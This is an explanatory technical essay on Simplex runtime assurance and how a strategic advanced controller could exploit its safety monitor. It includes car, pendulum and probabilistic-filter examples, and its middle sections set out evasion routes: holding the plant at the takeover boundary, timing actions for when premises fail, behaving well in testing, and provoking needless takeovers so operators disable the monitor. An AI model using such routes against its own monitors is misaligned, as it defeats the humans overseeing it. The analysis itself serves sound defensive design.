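# Simplex runtime assurance when the advanced controller acts strategically

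## How Simplex works and what a strategic controller changes

The Simplex architecture builds a control system from two controllers and a module that switches between them. The *advanced controller* performs well but is complex and unverified. The *safety controller* is simple enough for engineers to prove how it behaves. At each step, the *decision module* selects which controller's command reaches the *plant*, the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a pendulum balanced on a cart. The advanced controller normally runs the plant, and the safety controller takes over before the plant reaches a state from which it can't recover.

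Simplex is a form of *runtime assurance*, a family of methods that monitor a running controller and override it to preserve safety. A *safety filter* is a component that passes, corrects or replaces each proposed command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on the field, allows the advanced controller to be a human pilot, a neural network or any other unverified controller. It states that a properly built filter keeps the system safe for all time, "regardless of the chosen primary controller".

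Read literally, that covers a hostile controller. But the engineers who developed Simplex mostly had faulty software in mind, not a *strategic* controller. A strategic controller is an advanced controller whose behaviour has been selected, by training, an intruder or its own planning, for its effect on the monitor and the switch as well as on the plant. It might hold the plant at the edge of the safe region, wait to act until conditions are bad, or provoke a takeover that serves some other end. The proof of the guarantee is short and solid, but it relies on several premises that may not hold when the controller is strategic.

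### Origins in safe upgrades

Simplex was originally meant for upgrading industrial control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described factories that kept outdated software because nobody dared replace it on a running line. Ordinary redundancy, in which several computers run copies of a program and vote on the output, did not help. A new version running on a minority of the computers is outvoted, so the upgrade has no effect, while a bug in a version running on the majority makes the whole system fail. Simplex let a new controller drive the plant straight away, with a trusted one standing by. The team demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, inviting the audience to rewrite its control software, and even introduce bugs, while it was balancing. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control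 system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the same structure to a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

Sha then stated the general principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), written under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha's favourite example is the flight controls of the Boeing 777. The normal controller is new and sophisticated, the secondary controller derives from the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

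The 1995 report also considers malice. It describes a prototype with three computers, in which two check whether the third, the leader, keeps the plant within agreed constraints. If they find a violation, they vote the leader out within two sampling periods. Sha and colleagues claimed that this arrangement tolerates malicious attempts, even by someone with full administrative privileges, on the important condition that the attempts stay inside one of the three computers.

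### The recoverable region

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines *admissible states* as the plant states that violate no safety constraint. It defines the *recoverable region* as the set of admissible states from which the safety controller, if it takes over, keeps every future state admissible.

The architecture needs mathematics because the two sets differ. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides presenting Sha's article, Foo draws the admissible states as a polygon whose sides are limits such as a maximum engine speed. Switching at the edge of that polygon is too late, just as a driver cannot avoid a wall by braking just before touching it. The switch has to happen while the safety controller can still keep the system inside the polygon.

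How much earlier depends on the safety controller. Hobbs and colleagues use the term *viability kernel* for the largest set of states within which some permissible control law could keep the plant safe forever. A particular safety controller's recoverable region lies inside the kernel and is usually smaller, so a better controller may be able to recover the plant from a state outside that region.

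The standard construction, as Abdi and colleagues summarise it, approximates the plant by linear dynamics

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu,$$

where $x$ lists the state variables, measured from the point at which the plant should settle, and $u$ is the command. The safety controller applies $u = Kx$, with $K$ a fixed matrix of gains, so that under its control the plant obeys $\dot{x} = (A+BK)x$. An optimisation program takes the dynamics and the safety constraints and produces $K$ together with a second matrix $P$. From $P$ comes a single number for each state,

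$$V(x) = x^T P x,$$

which is zero at the settling point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path that the plant takes under the safety controller. A function with these properties is a *Lyapunov function*. The states with $V(x) < 1$ form an ellipsoid, and the program scales $P$ so that this ellipsoid fits inside the admissible states. If the constraints include the limits of the actuators, the safety controller also never needs more force inside the ellipsoid than the actuators can deliver.

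To see why the plant cannot leave, suppose the safety controller takes over at a state where $V$ is 0.9. The edge of the ellipsoid is where $V$ equals 1. To get out, the plant would have to pass through 0.95 and 0.99, and $V$ only ever falls. (The general theorem, which the course text *Underactuated Robotics* gives as Lyapunov's direct method, needs only that $V$ never rises.)

Hobbs and colleagues work through a small case. A mass moves along a line with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The safety controller pushes with $u = -x_1 - x_2$, and the Lyapunov function is

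$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

Differentiating $V$ along the motion cancels the cross terms and leaves $\dot{V} = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2$, which is negative everywhere except at the origin. The ellipse $V = 1$ reaches about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in velocity, so it fits inside the square of admissible states, and it covers roughly 69 per cent of the square's area. Some of the remaining 31 per cent is dangerous. For example, at position 0.95 and velocity 0.95 the mass is admissible but will soon overshoot. The safety controller could have handled the rest, but the ellipse excludes it. Regions that can be written down in advance are usually conservative in this way.

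For large or strongly nonlinear plants, even a conservative ellipsoid may be too hard to compute. The decision module can instead simulate the safety controller from the state in question and check whether the path stays admissible until it reaches a small region already known to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this method handles changing surroundings better, but that the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated path gets longer.

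### The guarantee and its proof

Let $R$ be the recoverable region. The decision module passes a command from the advanced controller only if every state the plant could reach at the next step under that command lies in $R$. Otherwise, it applies the safety controller's command. This guarantees that a plant that starts in $R$ stays in $R$, and therefore stays admissible, whatever commands the advanced controller issues.

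The proof is by induction over the steps. At step 0 the plant is in $R$ by assumption. Suppose it is in $R$ at step $k$. If the decision module passes the advanced controller's command, the next state is in $R$, because the module only passes commands that meet this condition. Otherwise the safety controller acts, and it keeps the plant in $R$. In both cases the plant is in $R$ at step $k+1$, so it is in $R$ at every step.

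Physical systems keep moving between steps, so the test must also cover the states they pass through. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) requires every state reachable during the coming decision period to be safe and every state reachable at the end of it to be recoverable. For this test, the paper models the advanced controller as "maximally nondeterministic", meaning that it may issue any command at any moment.

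The induction does not depend on how the advanced controller is likely to behave. It uses no failure rate and does not assume that errors are independent or rare. It already covers the worst possible sequence of commands, so malice alone does not break it. By contrast, when three teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote, the usual reliability formula, which Foo's slides reproduce, holds only if the faults in different versions are independent. If an intruder planted the same flaw in two versions, the formula would no longer hold.

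Sha (2008) makes the same point with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A fast, unverified sorter works on a list through a verified interface that lets it rearrange items but never add, change or delete one. A simple test then checks whether the output is in order. If the fast sorter runs out of time or gets the order wrong, a slow, verified sorter sorts the list instead. Sha notes that the result is correct for all possible fast sorters, including a human being.

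Even when everything works, the guarantee leaves the advanced controller considerable freedom. It can keep the plant anywhere in $R$, including very close to the edge, for as long as it likes. It can trigger a takeover whenever it can steer the plant to a state where the rule requires one. It can also do its job badly, since the proof covers only safety and not whether the plant accomplishes anything. These are side issues when the controller is buggy, but they are the options available to a strategic one.

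### Checking the state or checking the command

There are two ways of implementing the rule, and they give a strategic controller different amounts of room.

A *state check* uses only the plant's current state, not the proposed command, so it has to allow for the worst command. The advanced controller may stay in charge only where the plant would still be in $R$ after a full decision period of any command that the actuators allow. Those states form a smaller region inside $R$, surrounded by a buffer in which the safety controller has control. Without the buffer, a plant just inside the edge of the ellipsoid at one reading could be well outside at the next. Hobbs and colleagues therefore activate the safety controller once $1 - V(x)$ has dropped to some small positive $\varepsilon$. (Their printed inequality points the other way, but their explanation makes the intention clear.) A designer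 thinking about bugs might choose a modest $\varepsilon$ that works for years, since a bug would have to command full force outwards at exactly the wrong instant to cause a failure. A strategic controller could do so deliberately, so $\varepsilon$ has to be large enough for that case.

A *command check* predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to and passes the command only if that state lies in $R$. Hobbs and colleagues give this as their basic Simplex algorithm, and Abdi and colleagues describe a version that predicts what would happen if the advanced controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller acted from then on. A command check wastes less of the recoverable region than a state check, because a gentle command near the edge can pass where a violent one would fail. However, the trusted part of the system must predict the effect of each particular command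 accurately, and it must ensure that the actuators carry out the same command that the decision module examined. A state check mostly removes the second requirement, because its buffer already allows for anything the actuators could do, including carrying out a command that was tampered with after the check.

As Sha summarises the policy, Simplex rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". This is sensible for software that is probably fine, but it means that a controller selected to exploit the monitor will do so through commands the monitor accepts.

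### Five premises

The proof applies to a real system only as far as its model matches that system. The *trusted base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold: the decision module, the safety controller, and the sensors, actuators and hardware they use. The guarantee depends mainly on five premises.

1. The model of the plant is correct. Hobbs and colleagues say outright that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system deviates from the model significantly. The usual remedy is to replace the single predicted state with the set of all states that bounded errors and disturbances could produce, which is why the rule above speaks of every possible next state. That moves the premise to the bound, which somebody still has to get right. Physical damage can upset it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, observe that a physical failure may change the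 dynamics, and then the original Simplex design may no longer work.

2. The estimate of the state is true. The decision module tests a set of numbers from sensors, and if those numbers describe a recoverable state while the plant is in an unrecoverable one, the test succeeds and the guarantee has already gone. Abdi and colleagues list as an explicit assumption that faults do not alter sensor readings.

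3. The switch works on time and nothing can interfere with it. The safety controller and the decision module have to run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system underneath them is enough to void the proof. Abdi and colleagues reduce the danger by ordering the tasks. The safety controller runs first and leaves its command waiting at the actuator, and the decision module runs last and replaces that command only if the advanced controller's is acceptable. A decision module that dies silently therefore leaves the safe command in place. But they also assume that faults can only silence the trusted tasks and never change their logic or output. That seems reasonable for a crash. An intruder who controls the operating system may be able to do exactly what the assumption excludes, which is one reason to put the safety controller on separate hardware, as Sha's group proposed.

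4. The safety property covers the harms that matter. Formally, safety here is a list of inequalities on the state variables, and a harm that appears in none of them is one the guarantee does not address. Hobbs and colleagues mention that rapid switching between controllers can wear out actuators, and it can do so while every inequality holds. Even the sorting program has a gap of this kind. If several items share the same rank, the check accepts them in any order, so a sorter with a reason to favour one of them could always put it first.

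5. The monitor stays enabled. The induction is about a loop that contains a decision module, and if someone removes it there is nothing left to prove. An off switch is a normal feature of such systems, and in one fighter-aircraft system that Hobbs and colleagues discuss, the ability to switch the automation off was part of what led pilots to trust it.

The first three appear in engineering papers as modelling or fault assumptions. The other two concern what people chose to specify and what they will tolerate, and verifying the code cannot settle either one.

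### Why a strategic controller is a harder test

A weak premise is typically wrong under some unusual combination of state and command. Suppose the plant model is badly wrong for one combination in a billion. A faulty controller that issues ten commands a second, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, would hit such a combination about once in three years of continuous running. Even then, the mistake would matter only if the plant were near the edge of the recoverable region, so the false premise would probably go unnoticed.

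A controller selected for its effect on the monitor breaks the independence in that calculation. If hitting the bad combination is useful and the controller has some way to find it, the relevant figure is the effort the search takes. Once the search succeeds, the controller can repeat the combination as often as it can arrange it. The same goes for the second coincidence, since nothing prevents the controller from holding the plant at the edge beforehand. Three premises that each fail rarely, at different times, protect well against accidents but perhaps very little against a controller that can wait until they fail together.

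A long safe record with faulty controllers seems to be weak evidence of how the same system would fare against a strategic one, because most of that record comes from situations in which the weak premises never came into play. But the contrast between faulty and strategic controllers is easy to overstate. Real bugs are not random. A reversed sign, for example, can push the plant to the boundary on every run, which tests the switch fairly thoroughly, and engineers learn from it. A strategic controller may also lack the information or access to find a weak spot.

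### Three kinds of strategic controller

The induction applies equally to all strategic controllers because it allows any command. But these controllers get their information about the monitor from different sources, so they can try to undermine different premises of the induction.

Training can shape how a controller behaves around a monitor even if nothing in the controller represents the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, often run a safety filter during training. The filter's interventions then become part of the environment the controller learns from. If relying on the filter, or working just inside its threshold, earns more reward, training will tend to strengthen that behaviour. Such a controller can exploit only what training exposed it to, such as an error in the simulated plant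 or a harm that the safety property leaves out. It probably can't exploit an operating-system flaw that never affected its reward.

An intruder who has taken over the advanced controller can study the design beforehand and, unlike a trained policy, has no reason to stick to the commands that a controller normally sends. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) starts from the Stuxnet worm, which showed that software could attack industrial control systems once thought invulnerable to it. The intruder may also target the sensors, the scheduler and the decision module's memory. Access limits what the intruder can attack, so the assumptions most at risk are that the state estimates are true and that the switch is isolated.

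Lastly, a controller may plan against the monitor while it runs. It uses some model of the rule to predict how the decision module will respond, and picks its commands accordingly. Human operators have always been able to do this. Sha's list of unverifiable components includes a surgical patient with a button that releases morphine, where the pump must remain safe even if the patient acts unsafely. A patient who wants more than the safe dose has a motive to learn how the pump's limits work, and can then try pressing at other times or persuading a nurse to change the settings. A planning controller needs neither earlier training on a specific weakness nor stolen privileges. It can behave impeccably during testing and save a manoeuvre for when a sensor is degraded. If it can affect what the operators see, it may also be able to undermine the fifth premise, for instance by causing so many pointless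 takeovers that the operators turn the monitor off.

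## A braking car driven to the edge of the recoverable region

A car heading for a wall is one of the simplest plants with a recoverable region, so basic arithmetic is enough to work out what a strategic controller could do with it. The car in this section is a constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy calculation.

The car travels toward a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its brakes decelerate it at 5 m/s², and its engine can accelerate it at up to 3 m/s². The decision module checks the car's distance and speed every 0.1 s. The safety controller only applies full braking. A state is admissible if the car hasn't hit the wall.

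### Where the takeover has to come

A car that brakes at a rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If $b$ is 5 m/s², the recoverable region starts at 40 m when the car is travelling at 20 m/s and at 10 m when it is travelling at 10 m/s. The edge of the region is therefore a curve through combinations of speed and distance rather than a fixed point on the road.

A state check can't wait until 40 m, because it has to allow for the worst command before the next check, which here is full acceleration. In 0.1 s the car then covers

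$$20 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.1^2 = 2.015 \text{ m}$$

and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs

$$\frac{20.3^2}{2 \times 5} = 41.209 \text{ m}$$

to stop. So the safety controller must take over at any check that finds the car closer than 2.015 + 41.209 = 43.22 m. The extra 3.22 m is the switching margin. A command check would refuse full acceleration at the same distance, but it would let the car cruise on until 42 m, since a cruising car would still be 40 m from the wall one period later.

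Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of rules for how automated cars should keep their distance, contains the same sum. Under these rules, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains in a formal verification of them, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake however it likes within its limits, and a car that is too close must carry out a fixed evasive response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, treats the car's behaviour during its response time as arbitrary and takes full acceleration as the worst case. For one car following another, the safe distance is

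$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L},$$

where $\rho$ is the response time, $v$, $a$ and $b$ are the follower's speed, strongest acceleration and braking, and $v_L$ and $b_L$ are the leader's speed and hardest braking. A wall is a leader with no speed. The last term disappears, and a response time of 0.1 s gives 43.22 m again.

Suppose a strategic controller knows all these numbers. It arrives at a check exactly on the line, at 43.22 m, and accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the car is 41.21 m from the wall at 20.3 m/s, so the safety controller takes over and the car stops with its bumper just touching the wall. Any milder command would have left the car slower and further from the wall, and a real designer would add a margin of a metre or two. The controller can't repeat the burst, because at 20.3 m/s the line is at 44.48 m and the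 car is already past it. It could instead follow the line inwards, braking slightly more gently than the safety controller would, and keep control almost until the car stops. But no sequence of commands produces a crash, even if the controller knows exactly where the line is. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) proves the equivalent for plants that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. With an exact model, a filter that intervenes only at the boundary keeps the plant safe under any policy.

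### Weak brakes and a late switch

If the brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², perhaps because the pads are worn, but the decision module still uses 5, the same move by the controller ends in a crash. The takeover comes exactly when the rule requires it, but stopping from 20.3 m/s now takes 20.3²/9 = 45.79 m, and the car has only 41.21 m. It is about 4.6 m short of room and hits the wall at 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h. A distance sensor that read 4.6 m too high would leave a car with good brakes just as short of room.

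A late switch causes a similar problem. Suppose the brakes perform as modeled, but the handover takes 0.1 s longer than the designer allowed, and the engine keeps accelerating the car in the meantime. The car travels another 2.045 m and reaches 20.6 m/s, from which it needs 42.44 m to stop.

| Condition of the car | Room at takeover | Room needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes 5 m/s², switch on time | 41.21 m | 41.21 m | Stops at the wall |
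| Brakes 4.5 m/s², switch on time | 41.21 m | 45.79 m | Hits at 6.4 m/s |
| Brakes 5 m/s², switch 0.1 s late | 41.21 m | 44.48 m | Hits at 5.7 m/s |
| Brakes 4.5 m/s², switch 0.1 s late | 41.21 m | 49.20 m | Hits at 8.5 m/s |

The shortfall in the last row is 8 m, slightly more than the other two combined, because the late switch adds speed and the weak brakes take longer to remove it.

### Why ordinary driving hides the error

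The brakes in this example are always 10 per cent too weak, but even a lot of ordinary driving would never reveal it. A sensible controller that brakes at 2 m/s² and aims to stop 2 m short of the wall begins braking 102 m from the wall. It uses less than half of the car's actual braking capacity and never comes near the takeover line. The error can matter only in a thin layer of states where the decision module still leaves the advanced controller in charge, but one more period of acceleration would leave the car unable to stop before the wall. At 20 m/s that layer runs from 43.22 m to 47.80 m, and the car crosses it in less than a quarter of a second.

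The chance of a crash on a given approach is the chance that the car enters the layer multiplied by the chance that it crashes once there. Records of ordinary driving measure only the product. If ordinary controllers enter the layer and keep accelerating once in 100,000 approaches, and a crash always follows, a fleet that logged 50,000 approaches would have about a 60 per cent chance of recording no crashes. That record would support a claim of fewer than about 6 crashes per 100,000 approaches, but only for controllers that approach walls the same way. A strategic controller sets the first factor to one and crashes on its first attempt. A controller with no plan could do the same if training behind a filter had drawn it towards the boundary.

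The controller can keep the car in the layer only briefly when it approaches a wall, but much longer when it follows another car. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The leader would need 25 m to stop, so the RSS distance is 43.22 − 25 = 18.22 m. A strategic controller can legally hold that gap for hours, until the leader brakes hard. If the follower is accelerating at that moment and has weak brakes, it again has 4.6 m too little room to stop.

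The safe gap also depends on the leader's brakes. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers a car that estimates the road friction available to the vehicle in front, and identifies underestimating it as the dangerous error. An underestimate makes the leader's predicted stopping distance too long, so the computed gap is too small. If the leader can brake at 9 m/s², it stops in 22.2 m, and the follower loses 2.8 m of stopping room even if its own brakes work perfectly.

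Engineers can respond by deliberately driving the car to the takeover line on a test track, letting the safety controller act, and repeating this with worn pads and on wet tarmac. This measures the second factor directly, and for a plant with two state variables it might take an afternoon. The boundary for an aircraft or a walking robot has many more dimensions, so testers can sample only a little of it, and a strategic controller could exploit a single weak spot they missed.

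### Wider margins

The obvious repair is to design for the weakest braking that could occur. If the decision module assumes 4.5 m/s², the line at 20 m/s moves from 43.22 m to 47.80 m, and the strategic controller is harmless again.

Each extra metre of margin makes an accidental crash a little less likely, whether or not the margin covers the worst case, but a strategic controller drives up to the new limit. If the true braking is 4.4 m/s², the car still has about a metre too little room to stop, and the controller can choose when this happens. A margin against such a controller has to cover the actual worst case, and one that nearly covers it may give very little protection.

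Designing for worse road conditions makes the takeover happen much earlier. It comes at 70.7 m if the designer allows for a wet road and 3 m/s², and at 208 m for ice and 1 m/s². A car that followed the ice rule on a dry day would be almost useless in a town. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examine how RSS is affected when vehicles, slopes and road surfaces vary. They conclude that handling the worst case "may significantly lower vehicle permissiveness", and that in some situations nobody can guarantee safety. Conditions that change halfway through hard braking are especially difficult. They propose dividing driving conditions into small domains, each with its own bounds, and proving safety on the assumption that the car has switched to the right domain. This recovers most of the lost performance, but it also gives a strategic controller a new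 weakness to exploit. The controller would do best to wait until the car is on ice and the decision module is still using the dry-road bounds.

Other designs are meant to keep the margin no wider than necessary. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), the filter approves commands for an idealised model of the craft, a second controller adapts so that the real craft follows the model, and the margin covers the gap between the two. The margin shrinks as the craft follows the model more closely. A simulated quadcopter avoided obstacles this way despite errors in its model. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) addresses the concern that filters interfere too much. Its filter samples possible future command sequences and aims to override a command only when a safe continuation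 is unlikely to exist. This suits an advanced controller that is merely unreliable, but a strategic one could use the extra freedom to move closer to situations where the model is wrong.

The quality of these margins depends on parameters that someone must set for each place and job. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that when the parameters of humanoid robots' safety filters were badly set, ordinary task requests could lead the robots into states from which the filters could not recover.

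### Bounds on the probability of failure

Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind, have no hard upper limit and so no useful worst case. A designer who assumes a maximum gust must pick either a figure that a storm will eventually exceed or one so high that the plant has no room to operate. In *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019) instead accept a small probability of failure. The designer chooses a period, such as six hours, and a tolerable probability $\rho$ that the plant leaves its safe set during that period. A computer works out in advance, for every state and every amount of time remaining, the lowest probability of failure that the safety controller can achieve.

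At step $k$, the decision module passes the advanced controller's command only if

$$S_k\,(1 - q_k) \ge 1 - \rho.$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability of failing from now on if the plant executes this one command and the safety controller acts for the rest of the period. $S_k$ accounts for risks already taken and is the product of the plant's chances of surviving each earlier step, given the states it was in and the commands it executed.

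The paper tests this rule on two simulated plants, with a million runs of each. In the first, a room has to stay between 19 and 21°C for six hours, and the advanced controller never turns the heater on. Without the decision module, the room left that range in every run. With it, the room stayed within range in 99.02 per cent of runs, against a target of 99 per cent, and the module accepted 19.12 per cent of the controller's commands. In the second, the controller alternates a traffic light between red and green regardless of traffic. With the module in place, the road stayed below the density limit in 99.958 per cent of runs, against a target of 99.95 per cent, and the module accepted 8.51 per cent of commands. A competent controller would probably have more of its commands accepted, because both of these controllers perform about as badly as possible.

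Zhong and colleagues claim the bound for any advanced controller. A strategic controller would test this claim, which appears to be too strong. The proof in their appendix needs the inequality above to hold along every path the plant might take, including paths on which the module refused a command and the safety controller acted. The inequality can fail on those paths because, if the plant has by chance reached a poor state, even the safety controller's command may leave the product below $1 - \rho$.

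The bound can fail in a constructed two-step case with a tolerance of 1 per cent. The controller's first command fails with probability 0.4 per cent, leads to a bad state with probability 50 per cent, and otherwise leads to a good state. Every command from the bad state carries a 1 per cent risk, while the safety controller would carry no risk from the good state. The module calculates the total risk of the first command as 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 per cent, assuming that the safety controller acts afterwards, and accepts it. If the plant reaches the good state, the controller proposes a second command with a 0.6 per cent risk. $S_k$ is then 0.996 and the product is 0.996 × 0.994 = 0.99002, which is above the required 0.99, so the module accepts again. The total risk across the branches is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3, or about 1.2 per cent, which exceeds the tolerance.

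The extra risk comes from half a percentage point of the allowance that had covered the possibility of the bad state. When the plant reaches the good state instead, the rule releases that share and the controller uses it. A controller that takes risks only after good outcomes can do this deliberately, whereas the heater that stays off and the blind traffic light never would. To prevent this, the rule can fix in advance how much risk each possible next state may use, with an average no higher than the present allowance. A bound of this kind holds for every controller, by the same induction as before.

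*Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by an overlapping team, points out a different weakness in the earlier one. The earlier method replaces the continuous plant with a grid of discrete states and ignores the resulting error, so only experiments could confirm its guarantee. The later method bounds the difference between the plant and its simplified model and includes it in the probability, again for arbitrary advanced controllers.

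Even a sound bound of this type depends on assumptions whose failure a strategic controller can exploit. The noise must follow the assumed distribution, and each step's noise must be independent of the last. If a calm spell predicts another calm spell, or if the controller can see a gust coming and the module can't, the controller can pick its moment and the calculated risk is wrong. The bound also covers only a limited period. A controller that used its full 1 per cent allowance in every six-hour period would have about a 70 per cent chance of failing at least once in a month. An ordinary controller might use a tiny fraction of that allowance, so its record would again be a poor guide to the risk the bound permits.

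Filters that learn their safety estimates from data offer a still weaker guarantee. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the switching threshold as the filter's predictions turn out right or wrong. In a simulated car and a standard robotics test environment, this led to fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold. They prove that, in the long run, the share of steps on which the filter misjudges its own uncertainty stays below a chosen level, which they call a soft guarantee. At ten checks a second, a level of 1 per cent allows 360 misjudgements an hour. Most would be harmless while the car is far from the wall, but the bound doesn't prevent them from happening in the one second when it is close.

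### Monitoring the model with RSimplex

Instead of allowing for a wrong model in advance, the decision module could try to notice that the model has become wrong. This is the idea behind RSimplex, the version of Simplex that Wang and colleagues designed for plants that may suffer physical damage. They write the plant as

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + f(x,t),$$

where $f$ is everything that the model leaves out. A trusted monitor knows the commands and the resulting motion, so it can subtract the motion that the model explains and attribute the remainder to $f$. It then smooths the result to remove rapid fluctuations.

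This estimate doesn't depend on how the advanced controller behaves, because the controller's commands cancel out of the calculation. When Wang and colleagues sent random commands to a simulated pendulum, the estimate still matched the smoothed true disturbance almost exactly. Under the model's assumptions, an advanced controller therefore can't disguise damage by driving strangely.

RSimplex switches to the safety controller if the estimated disturbance exceeds a threshold or if the plant is about to leave its safety envelope, which is smaller than the usual ellipsoid. The safety controller also adapts by subtracting the estimated disturbance from its own command. It can't cancel the disturbance perfectly, so the plant may drift from the path the ideal model predicts. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on that drift and shrink the envelope by the same amount. In 5,000 simulated runs of an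 aircraft with a sudden physical failure, the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 s in 99.9 per cent of cases. It missed a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second because the smoothing removed it. The safety controller then still takes over later, when the plant is about to leave the envelope, but the plant takes longer to settle.

This approach again leaves less room to operate. A faster monitor and a more forceful safety controller reduce the drift, but Wang and colleagues warn that pushing both too far leaves little robustness and a small envelope. They recover some of that room by preparing several safety controllers and using the union of their envelopes. The designer still has to know a bound on $f$ in advance, so monitoring still depends on a worst-case assumption.

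In the car example, whether the monitor can detect a model error in time depends on the cause of the error. Suppose the brakes work properly but the road has a 5 per cent downhill gradient that the map omits. Gravity adds about 0.5 m/s², so the car can again decelerate at only 4.5 m/s². The monitor would detect this error on the way to the wall, because the car would gain more speed than its commands explain, and the safety controller could take over in time. Weak brakes, however, can't be detected until the car brakes. They are an actuator fault, and RSimplex explicitly assumes that there are none. If a strategic controller avoided braking, the monitor couldn't measure the fault until the takeover, when it would be too late. To detect weak brakes earlier, the trusted part of the system would have to brake briefly from time to time, regardless of the advanced controller's commands, and measure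 how well the brakes worked.

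## A pendulum whose controller has been hijacked: the Secure System Simplex Architecture

In the car example, the strategic controller could propose any command but could not tamper with the decision module. A real intruder may be able to. Mohan and colleagues explain that early Simplex designs put both controllers and the decision module in application software, so the guarantee held only if the operating system and the middleware (the software that passes messages between programs) also behaved correctly. If all three programs share a computer, an intruder with administrative rights can stop the decision module, alter the boundary it checks or send commands straight to the motor. Verifying the decision module's code doesn't prevent this, because the proof holds only if the computer runs the code as written.

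### Trusted parts on their own chip

The first remedy was designed to handle faults. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) pointed out that fault-tolerant application software, even when formally verified, leaves a system exposed to errors in the operating system, middleware and microprocessor. Their System-Level Simplex keeps the advanced controller on an ordinary processor and moves the decision module and safety controller to an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. An operating-system crash can then stop the advanced controller while the decision module and safety controller keep running and respond.

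The team deliberately caused faults in the controller software and the operating system of an inverted pendulum, and the design withstood them. The team also applied the design to a cardiac pacemaker. A case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009), used model checking, an exhaustive search of the states a design can reach, to help create and verify the decision logic, and then generated the hardware description from it.

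### A second monitor that measures time

In 2012, Mohan and colleagues used this division of hardware to defend against malware. In their Secure System Simplex Architecture, or S3A, the advanced controller is a program on a Linux PC. The plant is an inverted pendulum, whose rod must stay upright while its cart stays near the middle of a track. The sensors and motor connect to an FPGA, not the PC. Fifty times a second, the PC reads the rod's angle and the cart's position from the FPGA's memory, computes a motor command and writes it back. The decision module on the FPGA sends the motor either that command or the safety controller's. The PC can therefore reach the motor only through the decision module, which gets sensor readings without relying on the PC.

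S3A has a second monitor on the FPGA, which measures how long the PC's code takes to run and doesn't use the pendulum's state. Simple control code does nearly the same work in every iteration. In a trial of 100,000 iterations, most took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a spread of about 0.6 µs (millionths of a second). Code added by an intruder would take extra time. Security engineers call such incidental evidence a *side channel*. Attackers normally use side channels to extract secrets, but S3A uses this one to detect attacks.

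The PC sends the FPGA a short message when the control task starts and another when it ends. Between control tasks, the PC runs an idle task that also sends regular messages. Without these, an intruder could leave the control task alone and run malicious code in the gaps.

A finite-state machine on the FPGA tracks the sequence, changing state as messages arrive and timers expire. When the control task starts, the machine enters a state in which the end message would be too early. After 4.6 µs it enters a second state, in which it waits at most another 1.1 µs for the message. When the message arrives, the machine moves to a similar pair of states for the idle task. A separate timer checks that control tasks start at the right intervals. If a message comes too early, too late or out of order, the decision module hands control of the pendulum to the safety controller.

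### What the pendulum experiment measured

To imitate malware, Mohan and colleagues added a loop of arithmetic to the control code and ran it 1, 10 or 100 times per cycle. Even one pass pushed the run time outside the accepted range of 4.6 to 5.7 µs per iteration. The FPGA detects an overrun within 5.7 µs of the start of the control task.

For comparison, they measured how long ordinary Simplex, which monitors only the plant's state, would take to detect a hijacking. The hijacked controller applied full voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest. The check on the plant's state responded after five control iterations, or 100 ms. The paper's table instead gives 10,000 µs (10 ms), and Mohan and colleagues repeated the discrepancy in the peer-reviewed version of 2013. The 100 ms in the text is probably right, because five iterations at 50 Hz take that long and only that figure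 fits the claim that the timing monitor is "over four orders of magnitude" faster.

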